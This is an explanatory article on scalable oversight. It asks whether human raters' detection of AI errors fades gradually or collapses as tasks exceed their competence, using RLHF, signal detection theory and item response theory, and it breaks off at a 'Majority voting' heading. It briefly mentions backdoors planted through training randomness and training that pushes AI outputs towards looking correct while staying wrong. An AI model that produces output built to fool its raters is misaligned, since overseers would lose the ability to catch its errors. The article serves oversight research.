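# Whether human error detection declines gradually or collapses when tasks exceed the rater's competence

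## The question and the four possible shapes

In AI oversight, human error detection is people's ability to notice that an AI system's output is wrong. Companies that build AI systems depend on it because they pay people to rate outputs and then train the systems on those ratings. Raters catch fewer errors as the work gets harder, and the open question is what form the decline takes. Detection might fade gradually until raters do no better than guessing. It might hold steady and then collapse at some level of difficulty. It might fall below chance, so that raters prefer wrong answers to right ones. Or the pattern might differ between fields, such as programming and history.

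The shape matters because developers have a chance to notice a gradual decline before the ratings become useless, but may not have one if the decline is sudden. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) uses "scalable oversight" to mean the wider problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires.

### How ratings train a model

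The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied it to simulated robots and Atari video games. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better one, usually within five seconds. A separate program, the reward model, learned to give higher scores to the clips people preferred. The program controlling the robot or playing the game then adjusted its behaviour to raise its score. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, a movement that is easy to recognise but hard to specify in code.

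Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the same procedure for language models in three steps. Developers first train a model to respond to users' questions. They then collect people's preferences between responses and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. RLHF is now one of several training stages. For mathematics and code, developers also use automatic checks as the reward, so human ratings matter most where no such check exists.

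The reward model learns only what raters approve, so a miss (a wrong output that the rater approves) counts as a success in training.

Christiano and colleagues had to make an assumption about how raters err. If two clips have total scores r₁ and r₂, their basic formula gives the probability that a rater prefers the first as e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂). They added a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. The probability of preferring the better clip therefore rises from 50% when the two are equally good to 95% when one is far better. The assumption allows for noise but not for a rater who consistently prefers the worse clip, and it does not depend on whether the rater understands what the clips show. If raters did consistently prefer worse outputs, the same procedure would fit a reward model that ranks worse outputs higher.

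### Work beyond a rater's competence

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) includes a short program that illustrates the problem. ChatGPT was asked for a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses any file outside the folder "/safedir". Its answer checked whether the full path starts with "/safedir". This check looks right and passes the obvious tests, but the path to a folder named "/safedir_old" starts with the same characters, so the function would open files it should refuse.

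Suppose the rater writes Python every week but has never worked on security. A rater's competence is the highest level of difficulty at which they can reliably judge a given kind of work with the time and tools allowed, and this program is slightly beyond it. They may well miss the flaw on a first reading, but with an extra hour they might find it by running the code, trying odd folder names and reading the documentation.

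The same rater might instead be given code that trains a neural network. Jan Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, notes that someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a backdoor in the finished model. A rater who has never heard of this will see nothing odd in the line that sets the random numbers, and every test they think of will pass. An extra hour would help them little, because they don't know what to look for.

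### What "difficulty" means

A researcher has to define difficulty before describing how detection changes with it. Difficulty can mean at least three things: how hard the work is to produce, how hard it is to check, and how hard it is for a particular rater to check.

Checking an answer is often much easier or much harder than producing it. Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives examples of both. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes one sentence, but finding out whether it does people any good would take years. Some tasks fall in between, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, which takes about as much work to check as to do. Preparing an answer key or a thorough set of software tests beforehand can make a hard-to-check answer easy to check.

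How hard an error is to catch also depends on its source, so two wrong answers to the same question can differ a good deal in difficulty. *Variation in Verification* (2025) had 15 AI models check the answers of 15 others, and found that errors from stronger models were harder to detect. Weak models tended to contradict themselves or make other surface mistakes that gave the error away.

How hard an error is to detect can also depend on the individual rater. In a pretest for *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026), a programmer and two clinical psychologists reviewed a software specification containing planted errors. Only the programmer flagged a weakness that would let attackers slip commands into a database, while all three objected to an ethical problem in the same document. A sample of three can only illustrate the point, but no single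 difficulty score for the database flaw would fit both the programmer and the psychologists.

Even "hard to check" is a loose category. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares dividing tasks into easy and hard to verify with dividing birds into ravens and everything else. For example, a task that takes a lot of resources to check differs from one that nobody knows how to check. The choice of scale affects results. If a study orders its items by how long people need to produce them, and the answers are easy to check, as with a sudoku, detection may hardly fall.

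### Why accuracy can hide the answer

The other half of the measurement is how well raters do, and overall accuracy can be a badly misleading measure of that. If 900 of 1,000 outputs are correct, a rater who approves everything is 90% accurate, but their detection rate, the share of wrong outputs they flag, is zero.

A rater who looks for errors can score lower than one who approves everything. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that assesses teaching videos, experts caught 44% of planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of correct outputs. At those rates, a rater working through the same 1,000 outputs would catch 44 of the 100 errors and raise 90 false alarms. Their accuracy would be 85.4%, compared with 90% for approving everything.

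Accuracy can also fall when the rater's ability to detect errors hasn't changed. AI systems usually make more mistakes on harder tasks. If 90% of the easy outputs are correct, 60% of the middling ones and 30% of the hard ones, a rater who approves everything will score 90%, then 60%, then 30%. This looks like a decline that ends well below chance, but the rater's ability to detect errors was zero at every level of difficulty.

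A study needs the false alarm rate as well as the detection rate, because a rater is at chance when they flag wrong outputs no more often than correct ones. Signal detection theory turns the two rates into a measure of sensitivity (d′) and a measure of how readily the rater flags anything (the criterion). Researchers can also show raters one right and one wrong answer and ask which is right, so that guessing gives 50% whatever the system's usual error rate.

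### The four shapes

Suppose a researcher runs that paired test at five levels of difficulty. The invented figures below show the share of pairs in which raters pick the right answer.

| Shape | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual decline to chance | 95% | 85% | 73% | 61% | 51% |
| Cliff | 95% | 94% | 92% | 54% | 50% |
| Decline below chance | 95% | 82% | 64% | 45% | 31% |

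Evidence for a gradual decline would be a wide band of difficulty in which raters are right 60% or 70% of the time, with accuracy falling slightly as difficulty increases. This has to hold for individual raters as well as for the group average, because the average can decline smoothly when each rater's accuracy collapses at a different level of difficulty.

To show a cliff, a researcher needs a large fall in error detection between two neighbouring difficulty levels, and the fall should stay abrupt after the researcher adds finer levels between them. The difficulty scale must also be independent of the raters' own scores, such as the number of hours a specialist needs to check each item. Otherwise, compressing part of the scale can make a gradual decline look abrupt.

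Decline below chance means that raters reliably pick the wrong answer more than half the time, so reversing their ratings would make them more accurate. Ignorance alone cannot cause this, because people who understand nothing about a pair will score about 50%. Raters must be relying on something, perhaps a confident tone or a tidy layout, that accompanies wrong answers more often than right ones. The items must also be a fair sample of what the system produces, because a test made up of questions that people usually get wrong will produce below-chance scores by construction.

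The fourth possibility is that the shape differs between kinds of work. Evidence for this would be different shapes in different domains when raters and methods are comparable, say a slope for essays and a cliff for security code. If every domain showed a cliff, but at different points, that would still count as a cliff.

### Two expectations

Many researchers start from the view that checking is easier than producing, so ratings stay useful well past the rater's own skill. Leike defends this view with examples such as spectators who can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and buyers who can compare phones they could never build. His most quantitative example is NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. This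 agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because committees that each accepted a random quarter of submissions would agree on 62.5% of them, and committees with the same blind spot would agree while missing the same errors.

AI systems provide some support as well. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems, step by step. The models consistently judged a larger share of the steps correctly than they had got right. But a model that approved every step would have the same share for both, so the difference means only that the models flagged more wrong steps than correct ones, and they could still have missed most of their errors.

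The opposing expectation is that humans will eventually be unable to check model outputs. McAleese and colleagues wrote in 2024 that models would soon produce outputs that even seasoned experts could not reliably assess, and called this a fundamental limitation of RLHF. Their introduction also states that evaluating an output is typically faster and easier than demonstrating a good one. The two claims are consistent, because checking can be easier than producing and still become too hard. Leike, who co-wrote that paper, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because they could read and understand what their models produced. Once they cannot, he expects the work to resemble improving a score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust.

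Much of the disagreement is about whether errors are accidental. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, John Wentworth (2022) gives a counterexample from computer science to the intuition that checking work is easier than producing it. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no general method can decide, for every program, whether it stops. He argues that the intuition comes from problems whose solutions are easy to check. One reply to the post is that a customer can send back a baffling program and ask for a clearer one. The rejoinder is that this fails when the producer is searching for work that looks clear but is wrong. Leike accepts a version of this point and adds that checking may lose its advantage for code that is too risky to run. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on human feedback pushes AI-generated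 research towards appearing correct, which leaves errors that reviewers are unlikely to catch. If that is right, reviewers' accuracy falling below chance is a serious possibility, because the training favours outputs that fool people.

Neither expectation settles the shape. The claim that checking is easier than producing helps locate the limit of a rater's competence relative to the rater's own skill, but it doesn't describe what happens past that limit. Experts can also become unreliable at some point without a sudden collapse, because a gradual decline eventually crosses any threshold of reliability. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (Buck Shlegeris, 2024) makes the best case for a gradual decline. Shlegeris expects that people could understand most actions of early powerful AI systems if they spent long enough on each, and that the main constraint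 is how much time a developer can spend per action. More money would then buy more detection. Even so, a fixed time limit can produce a sharp drop. If a rater has one hour per program and the errors in harder programs all take two hours to find, detection will collapse as soon as the harder programs arrive.

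## Psychometric functions and signal detection theory

Psychologists who study perception have a standard equation for how performance changes as a task gets harder. Four numbers in it are enough to describe a slope, a cliff or a fall below chance. The equation is the psychometric function, which Wichmann and Hill (2000), in *The psychometric function I*, write as:

ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) F(x; α, β)

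In a vision experiment, x might be the contrast of a faint pattern and ψ(x) the share of trials on which an observer finds it. For error detection, x can be the difficulty of an item and ψ(x) the share of judgements a rater gets right at that difficulty. F is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, often the logistic curve, which is F = 1 / (1 + e^(β(x − α))) when x is difficulty.

The threshold, α, is the difficulty at which F has fallen halfway, and the slope, β, is how steeply it falls there. The guess rate, γ, is the level performance falls to when an item is far too hard. The lapse rate, λ, is how far performance stays below 100% when an item is very easy. Lapses come from blinks, slips of the finger and wandering attention, so they don't depend on difficulty.

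The three invented raters below take the paired test. Each has a threshold of 3 and a lapse rate of 2%.

| Rater | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1, γ = 0.5 | 92% | 85% | 74% | 63% | 56% |
| β = 6, γ = 0.5 | 98% | 98% | 74% | 50% | 50% |
| β = 1, γ = 0.3 | 90% | 80% | 64% | 48% | 38% |

β determines how abrupt the decline is. A logistic curve takes about 4.4/β units of difficulty to fall from 90% to 10% of its height. With β = 1, that is slightly more than the whole range in the table, and with β = 6, it is less than one level. No value of β separates a gradual decline from a collapse, and β depends on the units of difficulty. A fall between 10 and 20 hours of specialist work looks abrupt on a scale from minutes to months, but gradual on a scale from 8 to 24 hours.

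The parameter γ sets the level to which performance falls. Researchers who run paired tests usually fix it at 0.5 before they look at the data, which makes sense for faint patterns because someone who sees nothing can only guess. For AI outputs, fixing γ at 0.5 would rule out below-chance performance in advance, so γ has to be free to drop below 0.5, as in the third row. Even then, the curve can only fall as tasks get harder. No choice of the four parameters would fit if raters dropped below 50% on errors that look convincing, then returned to 50% on material they could not follow at all.

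### How lapses disguise a cliff

A researcher who ignores lapses can get the slope badly wrong. Wichmann and Hill give the example of an observer who does six blocks of about 50 trials in a visual detection task. In the easiest block, the observer gets the first 49 trials right, then blinks on the fiftieth, has to guess, and guesses wrong. The score for that block falls from 100% to 98%. That one trial lowers the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560 if the researcher assumes that lapses never happen, but only changes it to 1.062 if the researcher lets the lapse rate vary.

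A fitted curve that has to reach 100% assigns almost no probability to a mistake on a very easy item. When one occurs anyway, the fitting procedure can only account for it by making the whole curve shallower. In simulations of 672,000 data sets, Wichmann and Hill found that fixing the lapse rate at zero could make the slope look up to 30% gentler than it was. Collecting more trials shrank the margin of error but not the bias, so the wrong estimate looked more certain.

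In error detection, the bias makes a sudden collapse look gradual. It could also be larger than in a vision laboratory. Wichmann and Hill cap the lapse rate at 6% and suggest that an observer who lapses more often needs encouragement or replacement. Someone in their sixth hour of reading code may well skim more than one program in twenty.

### Sensitivity and the criterion

When raters judge one output at a time, γ for a rater at chance equals their false alarm rate rather than 50%. That rate might be 5% for a trusting rater and 60% for a suspicious one. Signal detection theory explains this floor, which the psychometric function only includes as a parameter.

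The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces signal detection theory to Gustav Fechner, who proposed in 1860 that the same weight feels a little heavier on one lift than on the next because the nervous system is noisy. On this view, someone who misjudges a weight is responding to a real but misleading impression, not guessing at random. Checking outputs for errors can work the same way. Every output seems wrong to the rater to some degree. Wrong outputs seem more wrong on average, but a correct proof may look odd and a flawed one may look fine. The rater flags any output that seems wrong enough to pass a cut-off, called the criterion.

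If the impressions from correct and wrong outputs follow two normal distributions with the same spread, two numbers describe the rater. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution, so z(0.84) is about 1, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two distributions, and a d′ of 0 means the rater cannot tell wrong outputs from correct ones. The criterion, c, is 0 when the rater favors neither flagging nor passing an output, and positive when they are reluctant to flag. Some authors leave out the minus sign, which reverses the sign of c.

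The formulas can also be used to calculate the two rates from d′ and c. The detection rate is Φ(d′/2 − c) and the false alarm rate is Φ(−d′/2 − c), where Φ is the inverse of z. The last column below gives the score the same rater would get in a paired test, Φ(d′/√2), which does not depend on the criterion.

| d′ | Detection, c = 0 | False alarms, c = 0 | Detection, c = 1 | False alarms, c = 1 | Paired test |
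|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 16% | 50% | 2% | 92% |
| 1 | 69% | 31% | 31% | 7% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 40% | 23% | 11% | 64% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 16% | 16% | 50% |

If a rater with a d′ of 2 becomes more deferential to the AI system, so that c rises from 0 to 1, the share of errors they catch falls from 84% to 50%. A neutral rater (c = 0) with no ability to detect errors (d′ = 0) also catches 50%. The two raters differ only in their false-alarm rates, which are 2% for the deferential rater and 50% for the one who is guessing.

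For the experts who checked assessments of teaching videos, the pooled hit rate of 44% and false-alarm rate of 10% give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1 and a criterion (c) of about 0.7. With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion, they would have caught about 71% of the errors but also raised false alarms on 29% of the correct outputs. Much of their apparently poor detection was therefore due to caution about objecting.

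Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that this is usually caused by a change in the inspectors' criterion, though it can look as if tiredness has reduced their sensitivity. They add that remedies for a changed criterion would fail if sensitivity were the problem.

Deference to an AI system can make a rater's detection rate collapse even when their skill declines gradually. Suppose a rater's d′ falls over four levels of difficulty, from 2 to 1.6, 1.2 and 0.8. At the third level the material starts to look unfamiliar, so the rater gives the AI system the benefit of the doubt and c jumps from 0 to 1. Their detection rate at the four levels is 84%, 79%, 34% and 27%. In a paired test the same rater would score 92%, 87%, 80% and 71%. A researcher who recorded only the detection rate would report a collapse of skill between the second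 and third levels, though most of the drop came from the change in c. The misses would still do the same damage to a training signal. But telling the rater to be more suspicious could repair much of this collapse, and it would not help a rater whose d′ had fallen to zero.

A loss of sensitivity can also be mistaken for growing deference. Suppose the errors get fainter but a rater always requires the same amount of visible evidence. If their false alarm rate stays at 16% while d′ falls from 2 to 1, 0.5 and 0, their detection rate falls from 84% to 50%, 31% and 16%. Meanwhile, c rises from 0 to 1, because c is the criterion's distance from the midpoint between the two distributions, and that midpoint moves as d′ falls. A rise in c at higher difficulty is therefore evidence of growing deference only if false alarms fall too.

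Textbooks rarely treat below-chance performance as a real effect. Stanislaw and Todorov attribute negative values of d′ to chance variation or to people confusing the two responses. With AI outputs, a negative d′ could be real if wrong answers look better than right ones, a particular concern with models trained for human approval. A rater with a d′ of −1 and a neutral criterion would flag 31% of wrong outputs and 69% of correct ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, the same rater would pick the right one 24% of the time.

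### ROC curves

The criterion can distort accuracy even when a test has equal numbers of right and wrong items. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares two people who are shown faces and have to say which ones they have seen before. One recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly claims to recognise 16% of the new ones. The other recognises 98% of the old faces and wrongly claims to recognise 50% of the new ones. Their accuracy is 84% and 74%, but both have a d′ of about 2.

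d′ depends on the assumption of two normal distributions with equal spread. In *Measuring memory is harder than you think*, Brady, Robinson and colleagues (2022) give an example where this assumption fails, using numbers abstracted from real memory data. Tim and John each see 1,000 objects, then try to pick them out from among 1,000 new ones. Tim recognises 900 of the old objects and wrongly claims to recognise 500 of the new ones. John recognises 800 and wrongly claims 150. All the usual measures, including d′, favour John. But if Tim had been as strict as John, he would have recognised 850 and wrongly claimed only 100, so Tim has the better memory. A single pair of hit and false alarm rates cannot show how someone would perform with a different criterion.

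To get around the problem, Brady and colleagues recommend either using the paired test, which has no criterion, or tracing the whole receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible criterion. Researchers usually trace the curve by asking raters how confident they are. If a rater marks each output from 1 ("certainly correct") to 6 ("certainly wrong"), the researcher can count only the sixes as flags, then the fives and sixes, and so on, which gives five points on the curve. The area under the curve is 0.5 for someone who cannot tell correct outputs from wrong ones and 1 for someone who never confuses them. It also equals the share of pairs that the rater would get right in the paired test.

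Researchers who study AI raters seldom have a reason to collect confidence ratings on outputs that the rater approved, but these ratings would show whether a rater who missed an error was at all suspicious of the output.

### Continuous and all-or-none detection

Signal detection theory assumes that a rater's evidence varies continuously, while threshold theories assume that it falls into discrete states. In the simplest threshold theory, a rater either detects an error or has no information about it and guesses. Suppose a rater detects 60% of errors outright and flags a share g of everything else. Their hit rate is then 0.6 + 0.4g and their false alarm rate is g. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC), which plots hit rate against false alarm rate, is therefore a straight line from 60% hits and no false alarms to 100% of both. Signal detection theory instead predicts a curved ROC that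 rises steeply at first and then flattens.

If evidence is continuous, the errors a rater approves will tend to look slightly more suspicious to them than the correct outputs they approve. A developer could then catch some of these errors by sending the least confident approvals to a second reviewer. If detection is all-or-none, the errors a rater approves look no more suspicious than the correct outputs, and a more suspicious rater only guesses more often that an output is wrong.

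The plainest evidence favours continuous theories. *Relative judgment theory and the mediation of facial recognition* notes that experiments on recognition memory almost always produce curved ROCs. Swets reviewed ROCs from many kinds of task and found that they form straight lines when plotted as z-scores, which overlapping normal distributions produce but threshold models do not. The slopes of those lines vary, however, which counts against the equal spreads that d′ assumes, because equal spreads would give a slope of exactly 1.

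Defenders of threshold theories have a good reply, which McAdoo, Key and Gronlund describe in their review of the dispute in *Stimulus Effects and the Mediation of Recognition Memory*. People use confidence scales differently, and an all-or-none process will produce a curved ROC if someone who has detected an item sometimes answers "fairly sure" instead of "certain". Researchers then tried to move the criterion directly, without confidence ratings, but successive teams drew opposite conclusions about which theory fitted better.

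In 2014, Kellen and Klauer tried to avoid the problem with a ranking test. People studied some words once and others three times. They then saw one studied word among two or three new ones and ranked them all by how likely they were to have seen each before. If memory is all-or-none, people who don't rank the studied word first have no memory of it, so on those trials they should rank it second equally often whether they studied it once or three times. They ranked it second more often when they had studied it three times, which supports continuous evidence.

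That did not end the argument. Kellen, Erdfelder and colleagues (2016) found that an older threshold model, in which new items can also cross the threshold, fitted the same ranking data at least as well as the standard signal detection model. In *Recognition-memory models and ranking tasks*, Malejka, Heck and Erdfelder (2022) showed that the ranking test rules out the usual threshold model only with an extra assumption. Kellen and Klauer (2015) analysed confidence ratings from nine earlier experiments, and the results favoured all-or-none memory.

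More recent work suggests that the answer depends on the task. McAdoo and colleagues had people study words such as "frog" and "table". When the new words in the test resembled the studied ones, as "chair" resembles "table", people's confidence ratings fitted a model of continuous evidence. When the new words were unrelated, such as "apple", the ratings fitted a model of all-or-none detection. *The simultaneous recognition of multiple words* found that all-or-none models better explained how people recognise pairs of words, but added that people may be dividing an underlying graded signal into categories to suit the task. Yonelinas (2023) reviewed ROC studies of visual working memory and concluded that both kinds of process contribute, in proportions that vary with the test. *Change detection and repetition detection reflect functionally distinct forms* also found that the symmetry of the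 ROCs changed with the type of test.

### Errors that depend on one fact

The difference-spotting experiments in *Bridging Consciousness and Cognition in Memory and Perception* (Aly and Yonelinas, 2012) are probably the closest parallel to checking an AI output. People first saw pairs of briefly flashed lines and judged whether they were the same. The ROCs fitted a model of continuous evidence almost perfectly. With pictures of buildings, faces and fractals, a second process appeared, in which people noticed about a third of the differences outright. They judged the rest by a graded sense of how well the pictures matched.

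They then compared two kinds of change of equal overall difficulty. Either the whole image stretched or shrank slightly, or a single feature appeared or vanished. People relied more on all-or-none noticing when a single feature changed, and more on a graded sense of match when the whole image did. In a further experiment, people saw each pair ten times and rated their confidence after every showing. When a single feature differed, confidence jumped abruptly to "certainly different" on 67% of trials and climbed there gradually on 6%. When the whole image differed, the figures were 56% and 25%. Only ten people took part in each condition, so the percentages are rough.

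When people suddenly noticed something, it was usually a difference. When the two pictures were identical, confidence jumped abruptly on only 11% of trials in the single-feature condition and 29% in the whole-image condition. Checking an output is similarly asymmetric, because a rater can prove it wrong by finding one flaw but needs more than one correct line to prove it right.

This suggests that a threshold model fits errors that depend on one fact. A rater who notices the problem with "/safedir_old" has a decisive reason to reject the file-opening program, while one who has never heard of backdoors hidden in random numbers has no evidence of that error. A continuous model is a better fit for a weak argument in an essay or slightly wrong emphasis in a summary, where an extra half hour adds to a general sense that something is wrong. The experiment with similar words is a reason for caution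 about the threshold model, because evidence looked graded when the words were similar, and a subtly wrong answer often closely resembles a right one. These are also studies of memory and vision, so applying them to code or mathematics is an analogy.

In these theories, the threshold makes detection of a single error all-or-none, but the detection rate over many errors can still decline gradually. Suppose detecting each error depends on knowing one fact, and a rater knows the relevant fact for 90% of the errors at the easiest level, then 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% at successively harder levels. The detection rate falls in even steps, even though each detection is all-or-none. A cliff appears only if the rater's knowledge runs out at about the same point for most errors, as it might when a programmer with no security training moves from ordinary bugs to security flaws.

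### Item response theory

The psychometric function assumes that the experimenter controls difficulty. Researchers can't set the difficulty of a flawed proof directly, as they can set the contrast of a pattern, so they often have to estimate it from how well people perform. Item response theory, which developed out of educational testing, estimates item difficulty and people's ability together.

Its simplest form is the Rasch model, after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. If θ is a rater's ability and b is the difficulty of an item, the chance that the rater judges the item correctly is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)). A rater whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and one who is two units better has an 88% chance. Later models add parameters one at a time. The two-parameter model multiplies θ − b by a, the item's discrimination, which sets how sharply the item separates strong raters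 from weak ones. The three-parameter model adds a floor, g, for guessing. The four-parameter model adds a ceiling, u, for slips:

P = g + (u − g) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

This is the psychometric function in different notation, with g for the guess rate, 1 − u for the lapse rate and a for the slope. As a grows without limit, the curve becomes a step, so every rater whose ability is above the item's difficulty gets it right and every rater below it gets it wrong. Louis Guttman built an attitude scale on this pattern in the 1940s, so that anyone who passes a hard item also passes all the easier ones. If error detection collapsed completely at the limit of a rater's competence, the results would form a Guttman scale, with each rater catching every error up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it.

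*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied item response models to the answers 192 AI models gave to 5,255 questions from eight safety tests, counting a safe or truthful response as correct. The Rasch model failed on all eight tests because discrimination varied roughly tenfold between questions. The two-parameter model was enough for most purposes, and adding guessing and slip parameters rarely improved the fit.

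Steepness is also hard to measure. If a question happens to divide the test-takers perfectly, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimate of a grows without limit. This can easily happen by chance when there are few test-takers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their 192 models into two halves, picked the 25 questions that looked steepest in one half, and checked them in the other. On two of the tests, these questions kept only 28% and 38% of their apparent discrimination. Adding mild prior assumptions about plausible values raised that to 68% and 76%. Few studies of human raters have anywhere near 192 participants, so an apparent cliff on a single item is very weak evidence of a real one. However, assumptions that rein in extreme slopes also make a real cliff look gentler.

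Item response theory has a deeper problem in distinguishing a gradual decline from a collapse. If a researcher doubles every ability and difficulty and halves every discrimination, the model predicts the same answers, so the slope is meaningful only relative to the spread of the raters and the items. In the Rasch model, the slope is 1 by definition. The difficulty scale therefore has to be independent of the raters' own answers.

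The evaluation group METR used an independent scale of this kind to measure AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on most of 170 tasks, estimated the rest, and used the time as the measure of difficulty. For each AI system they then fitted

p(success) = σ((log h − log t) · β)

where σ is the logistic curve, t is the time that people need for the task, and h is the length of task on which the system succeeds half the time. They found that the task length for 80% success was four to six times shorter than for 50%. Because the logistic curve is symmetrical, success should fall to 20% on tasks four to six times longer than h. A system with an h of two hours would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, and still manage 20% on tasks of 8 to 12 hours. That is a gentle slope, though it describes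 AI systems doing work and not people checking it.

METR's fits show two problems that could also arise when fitting curves to rater data. Success rates changed abruptly between tasks of under a minute and longer ones, where the tasks began to come from a different collection. A change in the kind of item can therefore be mistaken for a sudden change in difficulty. The time scale also depends on who is timed. On a small set of METR's own software issues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

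In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) propose using item response theory and signal detection theory to build profiles of AI agents. They suggest that a false statement may reflect a poorly placed criterion for asserting things as well as missing knowledge. All this work tests AI systems. To study oversight, a researcher would instead test the rater and count a correct verdict as success.

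### What a study has to record

A study that reports only how often raters caught errors in "easy" and "hard" work cannot show whether detection declines gradually or collapses, because both patterns can fit any two points. Telling them apart requires several levels of difficulty, with some close together where performance falls fastest. In the two-parameter model, the information an item provides is proportional to P(1 − P), so an item that a rater gets right half the time provides about five times as much information as one they get right 95% of the time. Very easy items are still useful for estimating the lapse rate, and only items far beyond the rater's competence can show how low performance eventually falls.

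Each difficulty level needs both correct and wrong outputs, because a false alarm rate measured on easy material may not hold once raters become more deferential. If a rater raises no false alarms, d′ can't be calculated, because z(0) is minus infinity. The usual correction replaces the 0 with 0.5/n, where n is the number of correct outputs. With only 20 correct outputs, this sets the false alarm rate at 2.5%, regardless of the rater's true rate.

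Each rater also has to make many judgements. With 20 pairs at each level, the difference between 85% right at one level and 73% at the next has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, which is larger than the difference. Wichmann and Hill found 120 trials per observer too few for reliable estimates in some designs. With 480 trials and a free lapse rate, the bias in the estimates almost disappeared. A vision experiment might run 480 trials in an afternoon, but a rater who needs an hour to check each program would take twelve working weeks.

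The researcher also can't show the same error repeatedly, as they would a faint pattern, because a rater who has found it once will remember it. The researcher instead needs many different errors of equal difficulty. In practice the errors will vary in difficulty, which flattens the psychometric curve.

Estimating rater ability and item difficulty together requires the raters to check overlapping sets of outputs, so that chains of shared items link all of them. If each rater checks a separate set, a low score may mean a weak rater or a hard set, and the data cannot separate the two. Items that everyone gets right or everyone gets wrong do not help to place raters on the scale, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed such items before fitting their models. In a study of error detection, that routine step would be a serious mistake, because the errors that every rater missed are the ones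 beyond everyone's competence, and removing them would leave out the hardest part of the curve.

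## How averaging, voting and length change the shape

A detection curve can describe one rater, the average of many raters or the majority verdict of a panel. These curves can have different shapes even when they come from the same judgements. The length of the work and the way a study scores it can also change a curve's shape.

### Averaging across raters

Suppose each rater judges 95% of pairs correctly up to a personal limit of difficulty and guesses beyond it, so each rater's accuracy drops suddenly. Their limits differ, and at five successive levels of difficulty, 100%, 80%, 50%, 20% and 0% of the raters are still within their limits. The group's average accuracy is then 95%, 86%, 73%, 59% and 50%. This almost matches the gradual decline in the earlier table of the four shapes, although no individual rater declines gradually.

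If each rater's curve is a cumulative normal with a width (standard deviation) of w, and thresholds vary normally between raters with a standard deviation of s, the group curve has a width of √(w² + s²). If s is one difficulty level, the group curve is 1.00 levels wide when every rater's limit is perfectly sharp (w = 0) and 1.12 levels wide when each rater's own curve is half a level wide (w = 0.5). A researcher who saw only the group curves could hardly tell the two groups apart.

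Psychologists met this problem in research on learning. *Slow or sudden*, a review of that research, traces it to the 1930s, when Krechevsky insisted that only the study of individual animals could give valid information about behaviour. In 1956, as *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* recounts, William Estes warned that an infinite variety of individual curves could produce the same average curve. If people discover a rule suddenly but at different times, the average at any moment mixes those who have the rule with those who don't, so the group seems to learn gradually. In *The learning curve*, Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam (2004) examined individual records from pigeons, rats, rabbits and mice. Most animals went abruptly from untrained to trained behaviour, while the group averages rose gradually. These studies followed learning over time, not performance against difficulty, but averaging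 works the same way in both cases.

The Psychonomic Society's *On being SMARTer than Vincent* gives an example of five people whose error curves rise equally steeply with difficulty, but whose average curve is much shallower. The usual method averages everyone's error rate at each difficulty. One remedy the article illustrates is to find the difficulty at which each person reaches a 10% error rate, average those difficulties, and repeat for 30%, 50% and so on. This recovers the shape of the individual curves exactly in the example, but it only works well in fairly simple cases. A more modern approach, a hierarchical model, estimates each person's curve and the differences between people together.

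Individual scores can distinguish the two explanations even when each rater does only a few trials. If raters have cliffs, half of them should get about 95% right at the middle level of the example above, and the other half about 50%. If they all decline gradually, everyone should get about 73% right. With 20 pairs per rater, 68% of gradual raters would get between 13 and 16 right, compared with 7% of raters with cliffs.

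A collapse in the group average is more informative about individual raters than a gradual decline, because an average of several curves cannot fall faster at any point than the steepest of them. If the same raters work at every difficulty level and their average score falls sharply, at least some of their individual scores must have fallen sharply too.

Which curve matters depends on how a developer uses the raters. If the developer spreads outputs over a large pool of people with different limits, the ratings get worse gradually as harder tasks exceed one rater's competence after another. But if one specialist has to approve each security-critical program, the curve that matters is the specialist's, including the point where their error detection collapses.

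### Majority voting

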